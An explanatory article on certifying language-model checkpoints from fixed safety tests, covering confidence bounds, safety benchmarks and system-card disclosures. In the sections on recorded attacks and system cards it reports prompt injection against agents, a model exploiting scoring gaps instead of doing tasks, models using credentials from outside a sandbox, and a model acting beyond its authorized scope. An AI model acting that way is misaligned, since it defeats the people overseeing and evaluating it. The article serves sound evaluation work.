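# Certifying AI model checkpoints before release from fixed safety tests

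## What does it mean to certify a checkpoint from stored tests?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each possible next token is. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Before releasing a checkpoint, a developer needs some reason to think it will not too often give harmful answers, write insecure code or fail in other ways that matter.

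Stored tests can supply part of the grounds for releasing a checkpoint. The developer runs the checkpoint on a static test set, which is a set of prompts or tasks fixed before the run, counts the failures, and uses the count to compute how high the underlying failure rate could reasonably be. The checkpoint passes if this upper estimate is no higher than a limit chosen beforehand. Certifying a checkpoint in this sense means making a statistical claim about a failure rate, which is much narrower than claiming that the model is safe. Much of the trouble with such claims comes from confusion over which failure rate is meant.

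Suppose a developer gives a checkpoint 520 red-team prompts (prompts written to provoke harmful responses), the number in the public dataset AdvBench, and collects one response to each. If none of the responses is harmful, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Kaur (2026) examines this same result in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. By Kaur's figures, a checkpoint that fails on one prompt in 10,000 would produce no harmful responses in such a test about 95% of the time.

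### The procedure, in order

The developer first freezes everything that shapes the responses: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each token. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model repeatedly on a single fixed prompt. They saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable. Counts that small could differ by luck, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also constructs a true/false test on which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises a model's expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. A test result therefore applies to the whole configuration, and a pass at one temperature does not establish that the model would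 pass at another.

A pass for one checkpoint does not automatically carry over to the next. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) describes a procedure that tests each frozen checkpoint separately. The procedure's certificates do not extend to an arbitrary later checkpoint without a further assumption, such as that performance never gets worse as training continues.

Freezing also requires records. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to log the model version, the provider serving it, the version of the test code, the prompt templates and the inference settings. The same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. Setting the temperature to zero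 does not remove chance from the test, because outputs still vary with such things as how the provider batches requests. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes red-teaming, but this advice applies to both.

The developer then chooses which test prompts to run, and how many, before seeing any response, and does not use those prompts in earlier tuning. If engineers had rewritten the system prompt until these 520 prompts stopped producing harm, the clean run would mostly show that the rewriting had worked on those prompts. The International Network counts tuning on the data used for the final result among the most common and consequential mistakes in its area.

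A grader then marks each response as a failure or not. The grader may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Nazeri and colleagues treat all of these as a black box that takes in text and returns 0 or 1. The grader's rule is part of the definition of failure, so a stricter grader that also flags borderline responses gives the same checkpoint a higher failure rate. This is why Kaur insists that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone.

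The developer now has k failures in n trials and must count both in the same unit. In the running example, a trial is one prompt with one response, so n = 520 and k = 0. Kaur gives a case that is easy to miscount: an expert who sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the reply before it, has run one trial, not a hundred. A repeat trial must start over with a different operator or random seed and share nothing with the first.

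The developer uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper confidence bound on the failure rate from k and n, then compares the bound with the risk limit. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a response to a prompt drawn from a stated population is a failure. The risk limit, ε, is the highest failure rate at which the checkpoint may pass. The error level, δ, is the highest probability the developer will accept of passing a checkpoint whose failure rate exceeds ε. The upper confidence bound is computed so that it falls below p with probability at most δ. If the bound is at most ε, the developer may issue a certificate, which states that the bound is at most ε and gives the assumptions behind that statement.

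Statistics does not determine ε or δ, so someone has to choose them. A developer might set ε at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent for the 520 prompts, but someone more worried about the harm could reasonably want both much lower. The developer has to set both values before running the test. A developer who picks the limit after seeing the result, or allows a second attempt after a failure, is following a different rule with a different chance of error.

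### The decision as a hypothesis test

The same comparison tests the hypothesis that the model's failure rate p is at or above the tolerance ε. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes this the null hypothesis, which stands unless the data overturn it, and the evaluator certifies the model by rejecting it. A checkpoint therefore passes only if one over the limit would have been unlikely to do so well, which a lack of known problems does not establish by itself.

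The bound and the test agree because the checkpoint passes only if the bound is at or below ε. If p is above ε, passing therefore requires the bound to be below p, which by construction happens with probability at most δ.

Certifying a checkpoint whose failure rate exceeds the limit is a false certification, or Type I error, and δ caps its probability. Rejecting a checkpoint that meets the limit is a Type II error, which δ does not cap. A procedure that rejected every checkpoint would never certify falsely, but it would be useless. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which studies tests of AI agents on multi-step tasks, rules out such a procedure in its definition of a valid evaluator. The evaluator must keep the probability of certifying at or below the error level for every unsafe value of the success probabilities, including those hardest to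 distinguish from safe ones, and must eventually certify when the true probabilities are all zero. In other cases it may return "unresolved". That is usually the right description of a checkpoint that does not pass, because a good checkpoint can miss certification when there are too few prompts.

### What the error level describes

A certificate at δ = 5 percent does not mean that the checkpoint has a 5 percent chance of being over the limit. An invented example shows how far the actual chance can be from 5 percent.

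At a fixed error level δ, the share of certificates that are false depends on how many of the tested checkpoints are over the limit. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 checkpoints over the years, of which 100 have failure rates just above ε. At δ = 5 percent, about 5 of those 100 will pass. If the test also passes 80 percent of the 900 good ones, or 720, then 5 of the 725 certified checkpoints are over the limit, which is less than 1 percent. Suppose a careless developer uses the same procedure, also at δ = 5 percent, on 1,000 checkpoints of which 900 have failure rates just above ε. About 45 of those pass, along with 80 of the 100 good ones, so more than a third of the certificates are false.

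So δ describes how often the procedure errs on checkpoints that are over the limit. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that a 5 percent error rate of this kind refers to many uses of a test, not to a single use, and holds only if all the test's assumptions hold. According to *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, people misread the rate as applying to a single use because they confuse what they know before seeing the data with what they know afterwards. Before the run, the developer can say that the bound has at most a 5 percent chance of landing below the true rate. After the run, the bound is a fixed number that either is below that checkpoint's true rate or is not.

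Estimating the probability that this particular checkpoint is over the limit requires a prior, a judgement of how likely that was before the test. Kaur takes this route too, multiplying prior odds by the weight of the test result. This gives the probability people actually want, but two honest people with different priors will get different answers, and outsiders have little reason to share a developer's prior about its own model.

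### Three quantities behind one score

A result such as "0 of 520" can mean at least three different things. The frozen checkpoint may answer the same prompt differently each time, so it has some probability θᵢ of failing on each prompt i.

- The failure rate on these very prompts is the average of θᵢ over the 520.
- The failure rate p is the average of θ over the whole population of prompts that the 520 are supposed to represent.
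- The failure rate in deployment is the average over the deployment distribution, the mix of requests and conditions the model meets after release.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of questions. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy has the larger uncertainty because it also accounts for chance in which questions were included in the set. The announcement compares several models on GPQA-Diamond, a question-and-answer benchmark, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

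Sampling more responses per prompt will not close this gap. If the developer ran each of the 520 prompts a thousand times, it would know the failure rate on those prompts almost exactly, but it would still have only 520 prompts. Miller works out a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that case, resampling the answers can remove at most two thirds of the variance in the average score. The remaining third comes from the selection of questions, and only adding more questions reduces it.

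The upper confidence bound applies to p only if the prompts behave like a random sample from the population. With one randomly drawn prompt and one response, the chance of failure is exactly p, however much θ varies from prompt to prompt. With n prompts drawn independently, k follows the binomial distribution that the usual bounds assume. Independence here means that, for someone who knows p, a failure on one prompt doesn't help predict whether the checkpoint fails on another.

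As an extreme case, suppose a checkpoint has p = 1 percent and all 520 prompts are rewordings of one request, so that it fails on all of them or on none. It then has a 99 percent chance of a clean run, the same as with a single prompt. If the 520 prompts were independent, the chance would be about half a percent. Real test sets lie somewhere between these extremes. For example, MGSM's 2,500 grade-school mathematics questions are 250 problems in several languages each, and we would expect a model's results on two translations of the same problem to be related.

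Treating red-team prompts as a random sample is a somewhat generous assumption. Miller acknowledges that the population behind a test is hypothetical, infinite and unseen. People write red-team prompts or have models generate them, rather than drawing them at random from a list of all harmful requests. The most defensible population is often a narrow one, such as "the prompts this team would produce with these methods for these categories of harm". Developers need to name such a population to make clear what p means, because otherwise readers will assume their own, and most will assume it is the prompts the model receives in deployment.

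The bound applies to deployment only under a further assumption. Kaur notes that a clean result on prompts from one distribution places no upper limit on the failure rate under another unless something links the two. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of this link the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it.

### Offline tests, leaderboards and safety cases

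Nazeri and colleagues classify their work as offline evaluation, and certifying a checkpoint from stored tests is also offline. The prompts are fixed, the responses go to a grader, and no user sees them. In an online test, such as a limited release to some customers, real people would receive whatever the checkpoint produced, including failures. An offline run is also repeatable, and if the developer keeps the full logs, a better grader can re-mark the old responses later. However, a stored collection contains no information about what users will ask.

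A certificate compares one checkpoint with a fixed risk limit, whereas a public leaderboard ranks models against each other by score. Miller observes that a model's test score usually means little until it is compared with other models' scores. A certificate doesn't depend on that comparison, so a model may rank first and still exceed the limit, or rank last and meet it. Ranking and certifying also require different amounts of data. By Kaur's calculation, a 520-prompt test has only about a 23 percent chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent, yet the same prompts can be enough to bound a single model's rate at 1 percent.

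A safety case covers more than a certificate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument may combine the clean run of 520 prompts with attacks by human experts, studies of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and findings about its internal workings. According to Kaur, a safety case has to show that several different kinds of evidence together justify deployment, while a statistical bound determines how much weight one of them can be given. The safety case should also include the reasons for thinking that the stored prompts resemble what users will send, because these can't be calculated from the 520 responses.

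## Which test sets are used, and what do developers report from them?

The 520 prompts in the running example come from AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They showed that adding a string of seemingly meaningless characters to the end of a harmful request could get a model to comply. To measure this, they needed requests that models would ordinarily refuse, which they got largely by showing an uncensored language model a few hand-written examples and having it write more. The entries are short, blunt instructions to do something harmful.

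"Zero failures on AdvBench" can describe two different tests. A developer who sends only the benchmark's instructions learns whether the checkpoint refuses blunt requests, which well-trained models mostly did already in 2023. A developer who adds attack strings to the instructions is sampling from a harder population of prompts, on which the failure rate may be much higher.

The usual way of scoring AdvBench is also crude. A program searches each response for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and marks the response as a failure if it finds none. It therefore passes a response that apologises and then complies, and fails one that is harmless nonsense.

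### HarmBench, StrongREJECT and their standing now

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues built HarmBench in 2024 so that researchers could compare attacks, and defences against them, on equal terms. Its 400 text prompts comprise 200 ordinary harmful requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 100 requests that refer to an accompanying passage. A language model trained by the researchers grades most of the responses, and a program checks responses to the copyright prompts for overlap with the original work. A single failure rate over all 400 prompts counts reciting song lyrics the same as helping someone make a weapon. This matters little if there are no failures, but four failures could be a minor problem or a very serious one.

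StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues published the same year, has 313 prompts and a more careful scoring rule. They thought earlier tests gave attacks too much credit for "empty jailbreaks", where the model stops refusing but produces nothing of use to a wrongdoer. Their grader gives a refusal a score of 0. It rates any other response on how specific and how convincing it is, and the average becomes a score between 0 and 1. The bounds in this field are calculated from a count of failures, so a developer using StrongREJECT has to decide beforehand which scores count as failures, because cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.5 can give different failure rates for the same responses.

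These collections are still widely used. Kaur calls AdvBench and HarmBench the two most widely cited adversarial benchmarks, and they remain useful for comparing attacks or repeating old experiments. They have become poor evidence about a new checkpoint, because the prompts have been public for years and any developer may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Kaur describes saturation, where nearly every model scores close to the maximum, as a structural consequence of making test sets public.

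Some safety benchmarks don't count harmful responses. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, and a model fails one by refusing it unnecessarily. SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety. The 2,100-question Chinese subset that Kaur examined leaves out items with highly sensitive keywords, because commercial providers' filters would have blocked them. A perfect score on either set would give no upper limit on how often a model helps with harmful requests.

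### AILuminate

AILuminate is a much larger benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Mattson, Liang, Vanschoren and many co-authors from industry, universities and public bodies introduced version 1.0 in *AILuminate* (2025). The benchmark covers twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to privacy and unqualified specialist advice. MLCommons now lists the safety test in English, French and Chinese, with over 24,000 prompts per language, and runs a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

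According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the prompts follow a written specification that describes the kinds of user who might send a hazardous prompt, sorts the prompts into types and defines which responses violate the standard. Several suppliers then wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test of about 12,000 prompts each. Hiding the official test limits how far developers can train for it. Anyone can download a demonstration set of 1,200 prompts taken from the practice test.

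The official prompts behind an AILuminate score are therefore roughly a large sample of the prompts these suppliers would write to this specification.

An ensemble of language models marks each response as violating the standard or not. MLCommons turns the share of violating responses into one of five grades, overall and for each hazard. Four of the grades depend on a reference, which MLCommons derives from two relatively small open-weight models.

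| Grade | Share of responses that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1 percent |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference share |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference share |

Only the top grade works like a risk limit, allowing at most 11 violations on 12,000 prompts. The other grades compare a model with a reference, so what they imply about the model's failure rate depends on that reference. For example, a model that violates the standard in 0.9 percent of its responses would earn Very Good against a reference share of 2 percent, but only Good against a reference share of 1 percent. Such grades may help a buyer choose between products, but a developer who needs the failure rate to be below some ε has to use the violation counts.

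Several frontier models received grades of Good or Very Good, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Every model tested did worse when testers added jailbreaks. The grades therefore describe how models respond to hazardous requests made without jailbreaks, and a developer who expects determined attackers needs a separate test with its own failure rate.

### Recorded attacks on agents

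An agent is a model that can act through tools, for instance by reading email, browsing or running code. This exposes it to prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions into something the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that produced the largest well-known record of such attacks. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 scenarios, such as shopping or handling private records, and an attack succeeded if it made the agent break a stated policy. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers assembled a fixed benchmark from the successful attacks to run on other models.

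The overall failure rate of about 3 percent (60,000 out of 1.8 million) doesn't describe any population a developer would care about, because the participants learned as they went, repeating what worked and giving up on what didn't. Kaur warns against counting adaptive probes like these as separate trials.

Replaying the stored attacks on a new checkpoint avoids part of this problem, because the prompts no longer change in response to the model. This measures the share of old attacks that still work. A low share is mostly evidence that the checkpoint resists attacks of the same kind, since developers had time to train against them and a new attacker would not stick to them.

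Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, now also publishes its own results for current models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the probability that prompt injection succeeds against an agent across 15 attacks. The probability ranges from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for one of Nvidia's open-weight models.

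In another of Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring, instead of doing the task, at a rate of 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 single runs would be 4 percent, so the figure presumably averages several runs of each scenario, but the test still covers only 25 scenarios.

### What system cards report

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the long documents released with new models. The 2026 cards rely heavily on test sets the developers built themselves. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations in-house for its *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, has separate sections on many topics, including challenging prompts, jailbreaks, prompt injection and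 obeying restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17.

In a fairly complete entry from 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76 percent (±0.29 percentage points) of requests that violated its usage policy. The rate was 98.45 percent (±0.46) when the model answered directly and 99.06 percent (±0.36) when it reasoned at length first.

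Readers can estimate the number of responses behind such a rate from its margin of error. If the margins are 95 percent intervals and the responses are independent, each mode had roughly 2,800 responses, or 5,500 in all. If the margins are single standard errors, the total was about 1,450. If Anthropic ran the same prompts in both modes, which would be a sensible way to compare them, there were fewer distinct prompts than responses. Readers would not have to guess if Anthropic reported the number of responses and the number of distinct prompts.

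The summaries in newer system cards mostly compare the new model with an earlier one. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single requests than Claude Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The model's results on election integrity were also slightly lower, but within the margin of error. These comparisons help a reader judge whether the new model is worse than the old one, but not whether either model is below a given limit.

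Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, and other models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from the rest of a computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

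The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of scenarios, but the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent, about four scenarios, could easily be. Because most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping, these figures measure how often a model breaks the rules when keeping them means failing the task, not how often it would break out during ordinary work.

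OpenAI's tests of disallowed content have a similar slant. The commentator Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5* (April 2026) that OpenAI builds them around especially hard cases. Failure rates on these tests should therefore be higher than in ordinary traffic. Hard cases are useful for finding weaknesses and telling models apart, but they are a poor basis for claiming that users will see either many or few failures, since nobody has established how much harder they are than real requests.

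Mowshowitz also discusses a test on which GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 97.1 percent, GPT-5.4-Thinking 99.8 percent and GPT-5.5 96.3 percent. If the remainder counts as failures, the failure rate rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent between the last two models. He thinks 99.8 percent was too high for a realistic test, and complains that OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what the test measures. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether GPT-5.5 is less safe or GPT-5.4-Thinking was unusually well suited to the test.

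### Kaur's review of nine disclosures

In July 2026 Kaur published a preliminary review of nine technical reports and model or system cards from frontier developers, covering GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 2, Claude 3, Claude 4, two generations of Gemini, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Across all nine, only one measured outcome came with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a binary harm rate. None of the documents gave the information about related prompts that a reader would need to interpret such a rate. The newest dates from May 2025, so the review can't show how the late-2026 cards compare.

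Even exact counts may not be enough to calculate the important rate. Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 held-out prompts. Taking the prompt as the unit, Kaur computes a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the four cases are prompts, not individual responses. The rate per response is more relevant to a claim about deployment because users receive responses, but Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from the card.

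If a prompt was counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the reported result is consistent with anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of the 1,640. That range may be wrong if the developer used a different rule for combining the five responses.

Kaur proposes a form that developers would fill in for each model and each category of harm. They would report the unit of a trial, the number of trials and failures in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, an estimate of how strongly related prompts fail together, and the upper confidence bound. They would also report how often the same procedure gets harmful output from a reference model known to be capable of producing it. If a red-teaming method rarely succeeds even on that model, a clean result on a new checkpoint is weak evidence that the checkpoint is safe.

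Most of these numbers should already be in the developer's logs, so the work of collecting them is a poor excuse for leaving them out. A developer might have other reasons to withhold some of them. For example, attackers could use a count for each category of weapon to decide which to try first. That risk wouldn't justify leaving out the denominator for an overall rate.

### Do the results decide a release?

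In the published cases, developers mostly use static safety tests to inform the release decision. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after finding that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also released Opus 5.5, which refused malicious requests in agent settings less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

Both decisions can be fairly defended. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, and found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests on Anthropic's own website. The tests therefore measured the models with less protection than users get, but this also means that readers can't use those rates as failure rates for the released configuration.

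Having a threshold doesn't make a test decisive either. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Those objections are reasonable, but they would have been more convincing if Anthropic had stated before the run what it would do with a score in that range. Anthropic lets outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions, but this is much weaker than a rule that a certain number of findings blocks release.

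Internal tests sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope and did things nobody had given it permission to do. The report includes no number of tests, failure rate or threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a threshold OpenAI had set in advance or whether people at OpenAI looked at what it had done and decided against release.

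Either would be a legitimate reason to hold back a model, and a developer who has seen it do something alarming doesn't need a confidence bound to do so. Developers need statistical evidence when they want to release the model, because a claim that its failure rate is low covers responses that nobody has seen yet.

### What official guidance asks for

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Under that chapter, evaluations should have internal validity, meaning that the results are sound within the test's own setting. The code's examples of evidence for this include large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power. Evaluations should also have external validity, meaning that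 the results carry over to conditions outside the test, and be described in enough detail to reproduce.

The code goes further than most system cards on how developers decide whether to proceed. Signatories define their criteria for accepting a serious risk in advance, and commit to proceeding only if the model meets them. But they choose the criteria themselves and need not express them as a failure rate with an error level.

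In the United States, NIST issued a draft in January 2026 called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft, which is also voluntary, advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, quantify the uncertainty in the score, publish enough about the test for others to interpret it, and claim no more than the results support. Statistical work by Keller and colleagues for NIST offers one way to calculate this uncertainty.

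Neither document sets a minimum number of prompts or a maximum failure rate. That is defensible, since the right thresholds depend on how rare and how serious the harm is. But a developer could follow the statistical advice in both documents, report a wide interval around a poor result, and still release the model if its own criteria allowed it. In the 520-prompt example, a developer following the advice would report that there were zero failures in 520 prompts, the grader's rule, whether the prompts carried attack strings, and an upper bound on the failure rate.

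## How is a test result turned into an upper bound on the failure rate?

If a checkpoint fails with probability p on each independently drawn prompt, it gets through n prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent and n = 520 this is about half a percent, so a clean run would be a surprising result from such a checkpoint. For p = 0.1 percent it is 59 percent, so a clean run is hardly evidence against that rate. Somewhere in between lies the rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly δ, and this rate is the upper confidence bound:

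(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With 520 prompts and δ = 5 percent, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or about 0.57 percent (one response in 174). The developer in the running example can therefore certify the checkpoint at a risk limit of 1 percent but not at 0.5 percent. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the stated population and that the grader marked every response correctly.

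A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer when p is small. In that case, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the equation becomes p ≈ −ln(δ)/n. For δ = 5 percent, −ln(δ) is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n, or 0.58 percent for 520 prompts. The shortcut always overestimates the bound, which is the safe direction, but it is less accurate with few prompts. With 10 prompts, it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

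The bound depends on δ only through its logarithm, so asking for much more confidence raises it only modestly. The same clean run gives a bound of 0.88 percent at δ = 1 percent and 1.32 percent at δ = 0.1 percent. Cutting δ fifty-fold, from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, raises the bound by a factor of 2.3.

### When some responses fail

Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. Instead of the probability of no failures, it uses the probability of k failures or fewer:

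P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n responses fail. The sum falls as p rises, so it equals δ at only one value of p, and that value is the bound. When k = 0, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ, and the formula reduces to the one for a clean run.

For 520 prompts at δ = 5 percent, one failure gives a bound of 0.91 percent, two give 1.21 percent and three give about 1.5 percent. A developer with a risk limit of 1 percent could tolerate one failure but not two.

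The bound is called exact because its guarantee doesn't depend on an approximation. If the true failure rate is p, the bound falls below p only when the test produces so few failures that the probability of seeing that many or fewer is less than δ. The probability of getting any such count, and so of the bound being wrong, is less than δ.

The real error rate is often lower still, because failures come in whole numbers. A checkpoint with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would have a 3.4 percent chance of at most one failure in 520 prompts. Allowing a second failure would raise this to 10.8 percent, so no rule based on the count alone has an error rate of exactly 5 percent.

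Software often returns a two-sided interval, but a developer certifying a checkpoint needs only an upper bound. A 95 percent two-sided interval allows 2.5 percent for error on each side, and its upper end for 0 failures in 520 tests is 0.71 percent. A one-sided bound allows the whole 5 percent on the upper side, which gives a lower bound. Kaur's two-sided interval for Claude 2 ends at 3.09 percent, while the one-sided bound is about 2.8 percent.

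### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality is a standard tool in machine-learning theory, and it gives a simpler bound. It applies to any independent results between 0 and 1, whether they are pass/fail marks or graded scores. It states that the observed average falls short of the true average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin to add to the observed rate:

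upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If 0 of 520 prompts produce a failure, the upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 5.4 percent, more than nine times the exact bound. To certify a risk limit of 1 percent with no failures, a developer needs 14,979 prompts with Hoeffding's inequality and 299 with the exact bound.

The difference is so large because Hoeffding's margin depends only on n and δ, not on the variance of the results. The variance of a single pass/fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a failure rate of 50 percent but 0.0099 at 1 percent, about 25 times smaller. The observed rate therefore varies much less from one test to another when failures are rare, but the margin has to be wide enough for the 50 percent case. In that case, Hoeffding's bound is fairly close to the exact bound. For 260 failures in 520 results, Hoeffding's formula gives 55.4 percent and the exact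 bound is 53.7 percent.

Halving the margin also takes four times as many prompts, whereas halving the exact bound after a run with no failures takes only twice as many.

A Hoeffding certificate is still valid, and a developer who uses one will certify bad checkpoints even less often than δ allows. But the developer will also fail many good checkpoints or carry out thousands of unnecessary model runs, both of which are avoidable when results are pass/fail.

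### The textbook interval after a clean run

The interval taught in most introductory courses has the opposite fault. It rests on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. The one-sided upper bound is

observed rate + z × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

where z is 1.645 for δ = 5 percent. If the observed rate is zero, the expression under the root is zero as well, and so is the bound. The formula would then certify the checkpoint at any risk limit above zero, after 520 clean responses or after one.

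With a few failures, the formula's upper bound looks more reasonable but is still too low. For three failures in 520, it gives 1.12 percent, while the exact bound is 1.48 percent. If a developer used the formula with a risk limit of 1.2 percent, a checkpoint failing at exactly that rate would pass about 13 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 20,000 test results each for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results, also did badly. After 520 results with no failures,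 it gives an interval of zero width, because redrawing from all zeros gives only zeros. Bowyer and colleagues also found zero-width intervals in published results on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

The 92.5 percent coverage is an average over all accuracies, most of them far from 0 and 1, while safety tests mostly concern accuracies close to those limits. At a true failure rate of 1 percent, a test of 100 prompts has a 37 percent chance of producing no failures. When that happens, the interval contains only zero and misses the true rate, so coverage at this failure rate can't exceed 63 percent.

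The approximation needs a fair number of failures, however many prompts the test has. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, 520 prompts produce about half a failure on average, which is too few. The paper's full title limits its warning to tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, but the paper does not give a safe number.

Bowyer and colleagues don't recommend Clopper–Pearson either, because they consider its intervals too wide. They prefer the Wilson interval, a better normal approximation that uses the variance at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. This is sensible advice for estimating a model's accuracy, but for certification δ is supposed to be a ceiling at every failure rate above the limit, and coverage that is right on average doesn't guarantee that.

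In the running example, the methods give similar bounds. The one-sided Wilson bound for 0 failures in 520 is 0.52 percent. A checkpoint with exactly that failure rate would show no failures 6.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than the promised 5 percent. The Bayesian bound with a uniform prior is 1 − 0.05^(1/521), and the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is the same formula with 520 in place of 521. Clopper–Pearson is only slightly higher than the other two here, so a developer who wants the guarantee loses very little by using it.

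### Harm scored on a scale

Some graders, such as StrongREJECT's, return a score instead of a pass or a fail. Unless the developer sets a cut-off above which a score counts as a failure, the upper bound and the risk limit have to apply to the average score. Limiting the average differs from limiting the failure rate, because an average of 0.01 could come from one fully harmful response in a hundred or from a hundred slightly harmful ones.

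Hoeffding's inequality covers this case but is as loose as before. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes three tighter alternatives. The empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the scores themselves:

average + √(2 × variance × ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The middle term is small when the scores are close together. The last term accounts for the risk that the estimated variance is too low, and it remains even when that estimate is zero. If all 520 responses score 0, the bound equals the last term, 1.7 percent, which is about three times the exact bound.

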